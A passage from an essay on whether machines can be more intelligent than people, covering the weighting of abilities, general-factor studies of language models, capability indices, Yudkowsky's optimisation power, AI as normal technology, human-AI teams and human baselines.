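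The philosopher P. D. Magnus reaches a similar conclusion in *Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues' article crediting AI with human-level intelligence. He objects more to their question than to their argument. He considers human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing.

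Health is also a grab bag that includes blood pressure, eyesight, digestion and much else, and there is often no answer to which of two fairly healthy people is healthier. But a marathon runner is plainly healthier than someone in intensive care. Magnus's point therefore casts doubt on close comparisons but not on very one-sided ones.

### Are people general?

Most definitions of AGI use people as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not general at all. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

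Goldfeder and colleagues accept that an educated adult can do an impressive range of things, but think evolution determined that range. Walking and recognising objects feel simple because survival depended on them, and engineers have found both very hard to reproduce. Chess feels difficult but turned out to be much easier for computers. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people mistake what comes naturally to them for what is simple, and don't notice what they can't do.

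The paper also disputes the idea that people are general because they can train for any task. Its counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He represents the limit of what human training can achieve at chess, yet it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. By that standard, he is good at chess only for a human.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

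Neither side's argument settles much. With unlimited time and paper, a patient clerk could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that beats Carlsen. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish people from ordinary computers. On the other hand, most possible problems, such as memorising a billion random digits, are of no interest to anyone, and it would be odd to call a person narrow for failing at one of them.

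Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. They infer that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources, so the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. This is good advice for an engineer with fixed resources, but a generalist with far greater resources could still beat both specialists. The theorem also covers all possible problems, including useless ones, so it doesn't rule out one system being better than people at everything people care about.

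The paper's own goal for AI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A machine with it could learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of progress is how fast the machine learns. This partly restores a single scale, because speeds are easy to compare. But if one system learns languages faster and another learns sports faster, somebody again has to choose how much weight to give each.

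### When the weights matter

The invented scores below, out of ten, show when a comparison needs weights and when it does not.

| | Recalling facts | Reasoning | Judging everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Machine A | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 2 |

Machine A beats people in every column, so it ranks higher under any positive weights, as it would on Legg and Hutter's measure.

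Machine B does much better than people in two columns and much worse in the third, judging everyday scenes. With equal weights it averages 6.67, compared with 5.67 for people. If judging everyday scenes instead has a weight of *w* and the other two abilities share the rest equally, people score 4.5 + 3.5*w* and machine B scores 9 − 7*w*. People score higher if *w* is more than three sevenths, or about 43%.

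Even people who agree on the weights may disagree about how to combine the scores. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula with an adjustable setting for this. At one setting, a strength makes up for a weakness in direct proportion. At the other extreme only the weakest ability counts, which suits tasks such as driving, where excellent spatial reasoning is no use to someone who hasn't learned to work the controls. As a compromise they choose the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. With equal weights, the three rules give these results:

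| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.67 | 5.43 | 4 |
| Machine A | 7.33 | 7.23 | 6 |
| Machine B | 6.67 | 5.45 | 2 |

Machine A wins under every rule. Machine B is well ahead of people on the ordinary average, almost level with them on the geometric mean, and far behind if the weakest ability determines the score. In a comparison like this, we can't say which is more intelligent until someone has chosen both the weights and the rule.

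### How much disagreement is reasonable?

If being more intelligent than someone meant coming out ahead on every conceivable weighting of abilities, hardly anyone would be more intelligent than anyone else. A toddler picks up a native accent more easily than her mother does, so a weighting based almost entirely on that ability would rank the toddler higher. Nobody believes the toddler is more intelligent, so some weightings must be unreasonable, and the view that intelligence has no single scale is plausible only if it excludes them.

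Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness. This commits them to some rankings, even though they deny that these come from a single quantity. The result is what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others have none.

One way to test a weighting is to apply it to people. Someone who gives everyday scenes 43% of the weight to keep people ahead of machine B should also accept that a sharp-eyed delivery driver is more intelligent than a brilliant mathematician with poor sight. If she doesn't, she has chosen the weights to get the result she wanted. Likewise, a defender of machine B who gives a high weight to recalling facts should accept that quiz champions are more intelligent than most scientists.

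This test is imperfect because nearly all adults can make sense of an ordinary street, so people rarely think about that ability when they compare one another. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers similarly look for what distinguishes candidates and take for granted the abilities that all candidates share, but they can't safely assume that a machine has those abilities. Such an ability may therefore deserve more weight in comparing machines with people than it gets in comparing people with each other.

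Prunty and colleagues provide some evidence about the weights people actually choose. They asked 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouse work to programming, which mental capabilities their main activities needed. For each activity, an employee picked the five most essential of 18 capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The answers converged on a shared core of capabilities. The survey concerned usefulness at work, not intelligence, and the employees may share blind spots, but it suggests that people's weights vary much less than is mathematically possible.

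A close comparison can have no answer even when the two sides are not equal. If machine B and people were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to machine B would put it ahead. But if some reasonable weightings put machine B well ahead and others put people well ahead, a tiny improvement will not make those weightings agree. The comparison would still have no answer, so the two were not equal before the improvement.

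How common such cases are depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose two systems compete in ten unrelated abilities, with an even chance in each. Each system has only about a one in a thousand chance of winning all ten. If the abilities always rise and fall together, the system that wins in one wins in all of them, and the weights never matter. Psychologists have studied how strongly abilities are correlated in people for more than a century.

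### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single variable, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained this pattern.

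Statisticians can summarise the pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the scores. One common method finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this total captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for people.

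The general factor predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95. These correlations count against the idea that human abilities are largely unrelated, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several separate intelligences. The general factor still leaves about half the variation unexplained, so two people with the same general score can have very different strengths.

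The factor does not show that there is a single ability in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the theory that one underlying capacity causes it. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation. In a simple version, the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will then share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. This is close to the figure for real tests, although nothing in the example corresponds to general intelligence. Other psychologists think abilities correlate because they help one another develop during childhood.

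A general factor also describes only the differences within a group. An ability that everyone in the group has to the same degree adds nothing to the factor, however important it is. Researchers have reported general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans, but these don't place a mouse on the human scale. Similarly, cars with more powerful engines tend to have higher top speeds and faster acceleration, but this doesn't show whether a car is a better vehicle than a boat.

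### Is there a general factor in language models?

Several researchers have treated language models as if they were people taking tests. An early paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability might harm another. The paper concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". With so few language models, however, its statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

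Their data also support a different description, in which the three factors divide up scores that mostly rise together. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single weighted total would capture at least 57% of the variation.

Ilić and Gignac used a far larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed those that were only small variations on others. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They named it "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it reflected intelligence. It might reflect achievement, as Gignac and Szodorai define the word.

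More recent studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, though two smaller factors are also larger than chance would produce. Krakauer gathered published results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. Among those 19, one component explained 90% of the variation.

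| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. For instance, Krakauer's method counts all the variation in the scores, whereas factor analysis separates the variation the tests share from the variation specific to each test.

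Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to weaken as developers specialise. In his data, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months, with each figure based on seven models. He reports 64% for the period after that, but this figure is based on only four models and a slightly different set of benchmarks, and he says four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Another possible explanation for the fall is that models are approaching full marks on the benchmarks. Their scores then bunch together, and the small differences between them tend to reflect chance more than ability, which weakens correlations even if no developer has specialised.

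He finds further evidence of specialisation in the scores left over after he removes the general factor. Leftover scores on different benchmarks mostly have negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this to mean that models improve in one area at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks had almost the same weight in the factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero. High scores on some benchmarks therefore require low scores on others, and with five benchmarks the average correlation will be close to −1/4 whether or not models specialise. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. They were still positive for competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and for school arithmetic and coding, which suggests some real differences between types of model.

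### Age, size and shared training

Suppose a school gives ten tests to all its pupils, aged five to fifteen. The older pupils will do better at nearly everything, and the results will show a very large general factor. Much of that factor will reflect age, so it will be weaker among pupils of the same age.

Language models differ in similar ways. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything because their developers set out to improve them. Krakauer therefore estimated how scores rose with release date and looked only at whether each model did better or worse than expected for its date. The general component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend over time accounts for only a small part of the factor.

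Larger models, meaning those with more weights, also generally do better. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns analysed results on 19 types of task and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Size could explain about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When he adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

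Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he added size to his statistical model and rescaled the scores, the factor split into two large ones, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one accounting for 14%. But almost the same split appeared when he rescaled the scores without including size, so the split is no evidence that size was responsible. The fall in the correlations is better evidence, but most of the correlation remained.

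Other influences are harder to remove. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so most of them will do well on subjects that the text covers well. Developers also work to improve their models on the same well-known benchmarks, and companies may release only the models that did well in private tests. If models differ in how much of this shared preparation they have had, their scores could show a general factor without any shared ability, much as pupils who spent more time at the same cramming school would score higher on every exam.

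General ability in models may still be real. Older children are more able than younger ones, partly because of their age. Likewise, size may be a cause of ability in models rather than an alternative to it, but we can't tell from the factor which explanation is correct. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses the same techniques, calls the analogy between models and human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

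Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. The studies challenge this part of their case for language models, whose abilities are strongly correlated on the usual written tests, so a single number fairly summarizes how one model compares with another. But the tests leave out much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel care about, such as handling objects, and the samples contain no people, so a scale that ranks models well may not be able to rank people alongside them.

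### Putting models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single number based on its scores on dozens of benchmarks. It uses a version of the curve with which psychologists analyse examination questions:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. If its capability is two units above the difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is 1, its expected score is 88%.

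This method can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, provided that other models link them, just as chess ratings can compare two people who have never played each other. Epoch set the units arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, 130 points and GPT-5 150 points, so the difference does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The index cannot show that intelligence has a single scale, because the formula assumes one. The formula works well for language models because the same tasks tend to be difficult for all of them, but people often find different tasks difficult. Suppose a benchmark of everyday scenes has a difficulty of 5 for models and a physics benchmark has a difficulty of 1, with $\alpha_b$ equal to 1 for both. A typical adult might score 95% on the scenes. To fit that score, her capability would have to be about 7.9, and the formula would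 then predict a physics score of 99.9%. If she scores 10% in physics, no single capability value can fit both results.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of decades of factor analysis of tests of human abilities. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrower skills at the bottom.

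Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten broad abilities and give each of them 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Neither model earned anything for storing long-term memories.

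The total depends heavily on that one ability. GPT-5 would score 63% if the ability were left out, and only 32% if it made up half of the total weight. Equal weights are a sensible convention, but nothing in the human data shows that the ten abilities matter equally. For most purposes the ten separate scores are more useful than the total, since a model that scores 90% overall might still be unable to remember anything it learned yesterday.

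The score also cannot show whether a machine is more intelligent than people. Each ability has a maximum of 10%, so a model gets no extra credit for mathematics beyond the level of a well-educated adult. This prevents a large strength in one ability from hiding a weakness in another. But a machine that matched such an adult in every ability would score 100%, the same as one that far surpassed her in all of them.

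Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is too narrow to be called a definition of general intelligence, because human abilities aren't general. This is a stronger objection to the name than to the test, since a list of human abilities is a reasonable place to look for anything that people can still do and machines cannot. If a machine reached the maximum in all ten abilities, it would at least match a well-educated adult in each, and the choice of weights would no longer affect its score.

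### Verdicts on the four cases

A pocket calculator would rank above people in intelligence only if arithmetic were given almost all the weight, and nobody would compare people that way. The same is true of a superhuman Go program and skill at Go. On this view, people can still say that both machines are much narrower than humans, even though no scale measures the difference.

The look-up table machine is a less clear case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence by what a system achieves by using information, and finding the right stored reply seems to count as using information. The table would then have a very strange kind of intelligence, which might match or exceed a person's in conversation but would be absent everywhere else. Someone who thinks the inner workings matter could add dimensions for them, and the table would score zero on those.

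Supporters of this view would say that there is currently no answer to whether the frontier language models of 2026 are more intelligent than people. The models' abilities are so uneven that different reasonable weightings of those abilities produce different rankings. One model can still be more capable than another, because models' scores on written tests tend to rise together. If a machine surpassed people in every ability that a reasonable person would count, it would rank above them under every reasonable weighting, and supporters of this view would have to accept that ranking even if they still rejected the idea of a single scale.

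## Power, tools and the choice of whom to compare

Some writers care less about a machine's intelligence than about its power to change the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, defines intelligence as power used efficiently across many fields, so a machine could outperform people without being more intelligent if it used far more resources. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people get their power mainly from tools, and they count AI as one. In their view, a machine that outperforms people only adds to what people can do.

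### Counting power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the idea that a powerful system brings about results that would hardly ever happen by chance. Anyone who rearranged the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. To measure what he calls optimisation power, one lists the possible outcomes, ranks them in the system's order of preference and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. If there are $N$ possible outcomes and $n$ of them are at least that good, the power in bits is

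$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

Suppose a safe has ten switches, each of which can be up or down. That makes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible settings. If only one of them opens the safe, a burglar who finds it has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so if four settings would open the safe, finding one of them takes only 8 bits.

This measures only the result. A reader pointed out that if resources are ignored, the best method is usually to try everything. In *Optimization*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing the power by the resources used. One burglar tries the settings in turn and needs about 512 attempts on average. Another can hear a faint click when a switch is set correctly, so she tests the switches separately and needs at most 10 tests. Both open the safe, but the first gets about 0.02 bits from each attempt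 and the second at least 1 bit from each test.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to evolution. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took millions of species and a vast amount of time. He calls it stupid by human standards because engineers achieve their results with far less. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" excludes anything that works in only one field. Chollet's formula also divides by the resources used, but his are knowledge and experience, whereas Yudkowsky's can include time, materials and the work that went into making the system.

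The number of bits depends heavily on how one lists the outcomes. If the list for a chess game is win, draw or loss, a win is worth only about 1.6 bits. But if a player chooses among 32 legal moves 40 times, and only one move is good enough each time, choosing correctly throughout takes 200 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* adds that the measure reflects how hard a result is to find, which may have little to do with how good it is. A machine's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a person's and only slightly better. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

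He also thinks that power is what matters in judging whether a machine is dangerous. If a machine wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if someone insists that it is mechanical and therefore not really intelligent.

### What Deep Blue spent

Deep Blue is a good test of the difference between power and efficiency, because its designers recorded how much searching it did. It beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe in *Deep Blue* how it chose a move. It worked through sequences of possible moves and replies, scored the position at the end of each sequence on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and used the scores to pick a move. In three minutes it could search every sequence to a depth of about six moves for each side, and it followed sequences with many forced moves much further.

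In searches that lasted more than a minute, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second. Its highest sustained speed in the match was 330 million. The 200 million given in IBM's *Deep Blue* is close to the machine's typical speed in quiet positions. IBM estimates that a player as good as Kasparov considers about three positions a second. At these rates, Kasparov would consider about 540 positions in three minutes, and Deep Blue would examine nearly 23 billion, or 42 million times as many.

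The match was close, so the two sides had roughly equal power over the board, however one lists the outcomes. If the resource is positions examined, Kasparov was far more efficient. He had reached a similar conclusion after beating an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, writing in TIME that he had seen signs of intelligence, but of "an inefficient, inflexible kind". In a 1999 email, Yudkowsky attributed the 1997 result to "simply brute force".

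Deep Blue's engineers more than doubled the number of chess chips after the 1996 defeat, but they spent most of the time between the matches improving how the machine judged positions. A faster machine that judged positions the old way might well have lost again.

Measuring computation instead of positions reverses the comparison. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does, and noted that chess machines reached champion level with about 3% of that amount (Moravec 1998). By this count, Deep Blue did slightly better than Kasparov with much less computing. Moravec's explanation is that Kasparov could probably apply only about 3% of his brainpower to chess. Counting positions is misleading for a similar reason, since Kasparov may have done a great deal of unconscious processing for each position he considered.

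Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify which resource to count. Deep Blue still doesn't count as more intelligent than Kasparov under it, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and much of the other 97% of Kasparov's brain supported everything else he could do.

Stockfish, a later chess program, can play at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*. Inefficiency is therefore a much weaker reason to deny that Stockfish is intelligent than it was for Deep Blue, but Stockfish still only plays chess.

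### People and their tools

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They break "intelligence" down into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their argument about people and machines can be set out in five steps:

1. The main hopes and fears about very intelligent machines are really about how much power the machines would have.
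2. People today have much the same brains as people had thousands of years ago but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.
3. So biology does not fix the limits of human power.
4. AI is another tool, and people who use it can do what it does as well as what they could do already.
5. So there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

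The second step is convincing, because a modern surveyor with a satellite receiver can do things no ancient surveyor could, and nobody thinks she needs a better brain to do them. Narayanan and Kapoor even suggest that modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

But this doesn't show that intelligence matters little. A chimpanzee with the same receiver still couldn't survey a field. People also had to invent the receiver, so some of the power of tools comes indirectly from intelligence.

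Narayanan's second reason to doubt that machines will far outperform people is that, he argues, most tasks aren't like chess. In slides on the same theme, he distinguishes three limits on human ability. In chess, the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates more can play far better. In writing, he thinks the limit is intrinsic to the task, which presumably means there is little room to improve on the best human writers. In medical research, the limit is knowledge, and faster thinking can't replace experiments that nobody has done.

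That may be true of most tasks, but chess is an exception, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that research mathematics is another. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a model can try thousands of approaches at once. It is an empirical question how many other tasks are like this, but the more there are, the more room a machine has to outperform people.

### The idle user

The fourth step has a weakness. An eight-year-old can beat the world chess champion by copying moves from a program on her phone. Together, the child and the phone have great power over the board, but the child only copies, like Jones with his two grandmasters. Nobody would say she had become better at chess than the champion, let alone more intelligent. If a tool does all the work, the skill belongs to the tool, even though the user benefits from the result.

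Narayanan can reply that users will still have work to do, since he predicts that most work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. A client who commissions a house has a similar role. She chooses the site, the budget and the number of bedrooms, and can dismiss the architect. This is a good reason to say that she has the power, but not that she is better at designing houses. She may need an architect precisely because she can't design a house herself.

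The reply also depends on AI staying under people's control. In the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one participant reads Narayanan as expecting a slower path to very capable AI, including systems that could run a company without human input. The owner of such a company might know little about its decisions and be unable to judge them. She would still have legal control, but she would use the machine much as a shareholder uses a chief executive.

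Letting people use the machine they are being compared with also biases the comparison in their favor, because whatever the machine can do, they can do with it. By this method, no calculator could outperform people at arithmetic, since people can use calculators. No evidence could then count against the claim in step 5, but the claim would not show how the machine compares with people working without it.

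People with a machine sometimes do worse than the machine would alone. A person on horseback is faster than a person on foot, but the horse does the running and would go faster without a rider.

### Whether people improve the machine

Chess was the first field in which people and machines regularly played as teams. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited the way the amateurs had managed their machines. So a person could still improve on a strong chess engine's play eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

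Engines are much stronger now, and there is little public evidence that a person can still improve on the best engines' play in a normal timed game. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and can use engines, but nearly all games between the leading players are drawn. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a very skilled person has almost no room to add anything.

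The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI, by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is a fairly small gap. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
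|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across the experiments, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine, while those who are bad at it overrule it at the wrong moments. The combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

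Studies of language models have found even larger losses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 92%. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

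These models are now old, and practice or better design might help people use newer ones well. But the studies show that giving people a machine does not automatically give them its abilities. They also have to ask the right questions and recognise a good answer.

People using AI can also outperform AI alone, as when Alpöge steered Claude to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He was an expert working in his own field, which fits the finding that skilled people gain most from working with AI. Whether the combination outperforms AI alone therefore depends on the people and the task, and we can't determine it in advance from any definition of intelligence.

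### Choosing the opponent

The phrase "more intelligent than people" doesn't specify which people, or which tools they may use. A superhuman Go program beats any unaided player. It would probably do no better than break even over many games against an expert who may consult the same program. An organisation such as DeepMind might respond by building a stronger program.

Maguire and colleagues compare the machine with all of humanity. They concede that no individual may ever beat the best Go program again, but they expect humanity to keep replacing the best program with a better one. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 within two years. They conclude that humanity must know something about Go that the defeated program lacks. They also hold that a machine's output only reflects the stored work of the people who built it, so a machine can surpass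 individuals but not humanity.

Crediting a Go program's skill to its developers attributes to them knowledge of Go that they may not have. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, so its developers needed to know more about how to train programs than about Go. Similarly, a violin maker doesn't need to play better than the soloist who uses her violin. A pupil can also surpass her teachers, which would be impossible if stored work always belonged to the people who supplied it.

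If people show superiority at Go by building a better Go program, then a machine that designed the next program without help would be superior too. Maguire and colleagues might answer that people built the designer, but then people would count as superior whatever machines did. They admit that claims of humanity's ultimate superiority rest on intuitions that nobody can prove.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, has the same difficulty in trying to define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with people. People become more capable as their technology improves, so the standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

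Their solution is to fix the technology at a past date. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work together well for ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It would have to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, and on virtually all tasks that matter to people. The date prevents the experts from using a superintelligence themselves, since they could not build one within the ten years with the technology of 2010.

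Nobody can run this contest, because today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. Some historical cases can serve as substitutes. By 2010, mathematicians had already tried for decades to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's agents apparently settled it within four days. But tens of thousands of experts never spent ten years working on it, so even this case doesn't show that the agents would have beaten such a group. It also covers only one kind of task.

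Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence". A system would meet it if the system alone did virtually as well as the system together with a large group of people. The comparison with teams is then the test itself, and it measures whether people have anything left to add. A model that does better without its users in a medical experiment does not meet the definition on that evidence, because better-trained users might still have improved its results. They prefer the first definition, partly because the second could be misleading. Even if people could no longer add any thinking, the system would still need them to say which results were useful and worthwhile.

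Whom to compare a machine with depends on the purpose of the comparison. A teacher bans calculators from an arithmetic test to find out what the pupils can do, while a firm lets its accountant use a spreadsheet because it wants the accounts done. Anyone deciding whether to replace the accountant should compare the machine with her and her spreadsheet, and anyone worried about machines taking control should compare machines with whole organisations and governments. But when people ask whether one person is more intelligent than another, they normally mean without help from a third. By the same standard, a machine has to outperform a person working without it to be more intelligent than that person, but it doesn't have to outperform humanity as a whole or its own users.

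### Power in the four cases

A pocket calculator has considerable power in its own field. The product of two ten-digit numbers can have 20 digits, and picking the right number out of 10<sup>20</sup> takes about 66 bits. The calculator uses almost no energy to do this, so it is also efficient. Yudkowsky would still not call it intelligent, because it works in only one field. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, it just makes its owners better at arithmetic.

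The superhuman Go program has more power over the board than any unaided person, but it has no power outside the game. So it can outplay everyone without being more intelligent than any of them in Yudkowsky's sense, no matter how efficient it becomes.

The look-up table machine would have enormous power in conversation, but only because someone had already filled in every entry. If that work and the table itself, which would be larger than the universe, count as resources, the machine's intelligence is close to zero on Yudkowsky's measure. But a low score would not make a table that gave perfect military advice any less dangerous.

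The assessment of a frontier language model depends on its resources and on whom it is compared with. It covers far more fields than the other three, and it answers many questions faster than an expert could, but its training used vast amounts of computing. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't determine how to divide that computing among its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that the model is more intelligent than the people who use it, even though it performs better without some of them involved. It already outperforms one unaided person at a wide range of written tasks. It has not been shown to outperform a large organisation in every area, and that comparison would also depend on the model's access, since a model that can only send text to one reader has much less power than the same model with a bank account and a staff.

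## What comparisons between machines and people can show

Suppose a language model correctly answers 85% of the questions in a chemistry benchmark and a group of chemists correctly answers 70%. A newspaper infers from these scores that the model is more capable at chemistry than chemists are, and a columnist infers from this greater capability that the model is more intelligent.

The newspaper needs evidence that the chemists took the test under fair conditions, that the model had not already seen the questions, and that the marking was correct. Even if the newspaper is right, the columnist still needs a definition of intelligence and a reason to think that success at chemistry is a sign of intelligence in a machine.

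### Who the people were

The chemists' 70% is a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Researchers often don't state the group or the conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) examines claims that AI had outperformed people at language tasks and image recognition. Some of the studies behind these claims didn't report how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied, and one claim about image recognition relied on a single person.

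Several other papers report such comparisons, and they show how much baselines differ. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests biology skills that matter for biosecurity, and *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in experimental research. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers a wider mix of questions.

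| Study | People | Time | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ABC-Bench* | Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience | Up to 5 hours per task | None |
| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers with experience related to their task | Same limit as the AI systems, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading | For coding only |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Two people per task | About 4 hours per task | An AI coding assistant |
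| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 424 online fact checkers | About 3 minutes per question | Any, but not AI alone |

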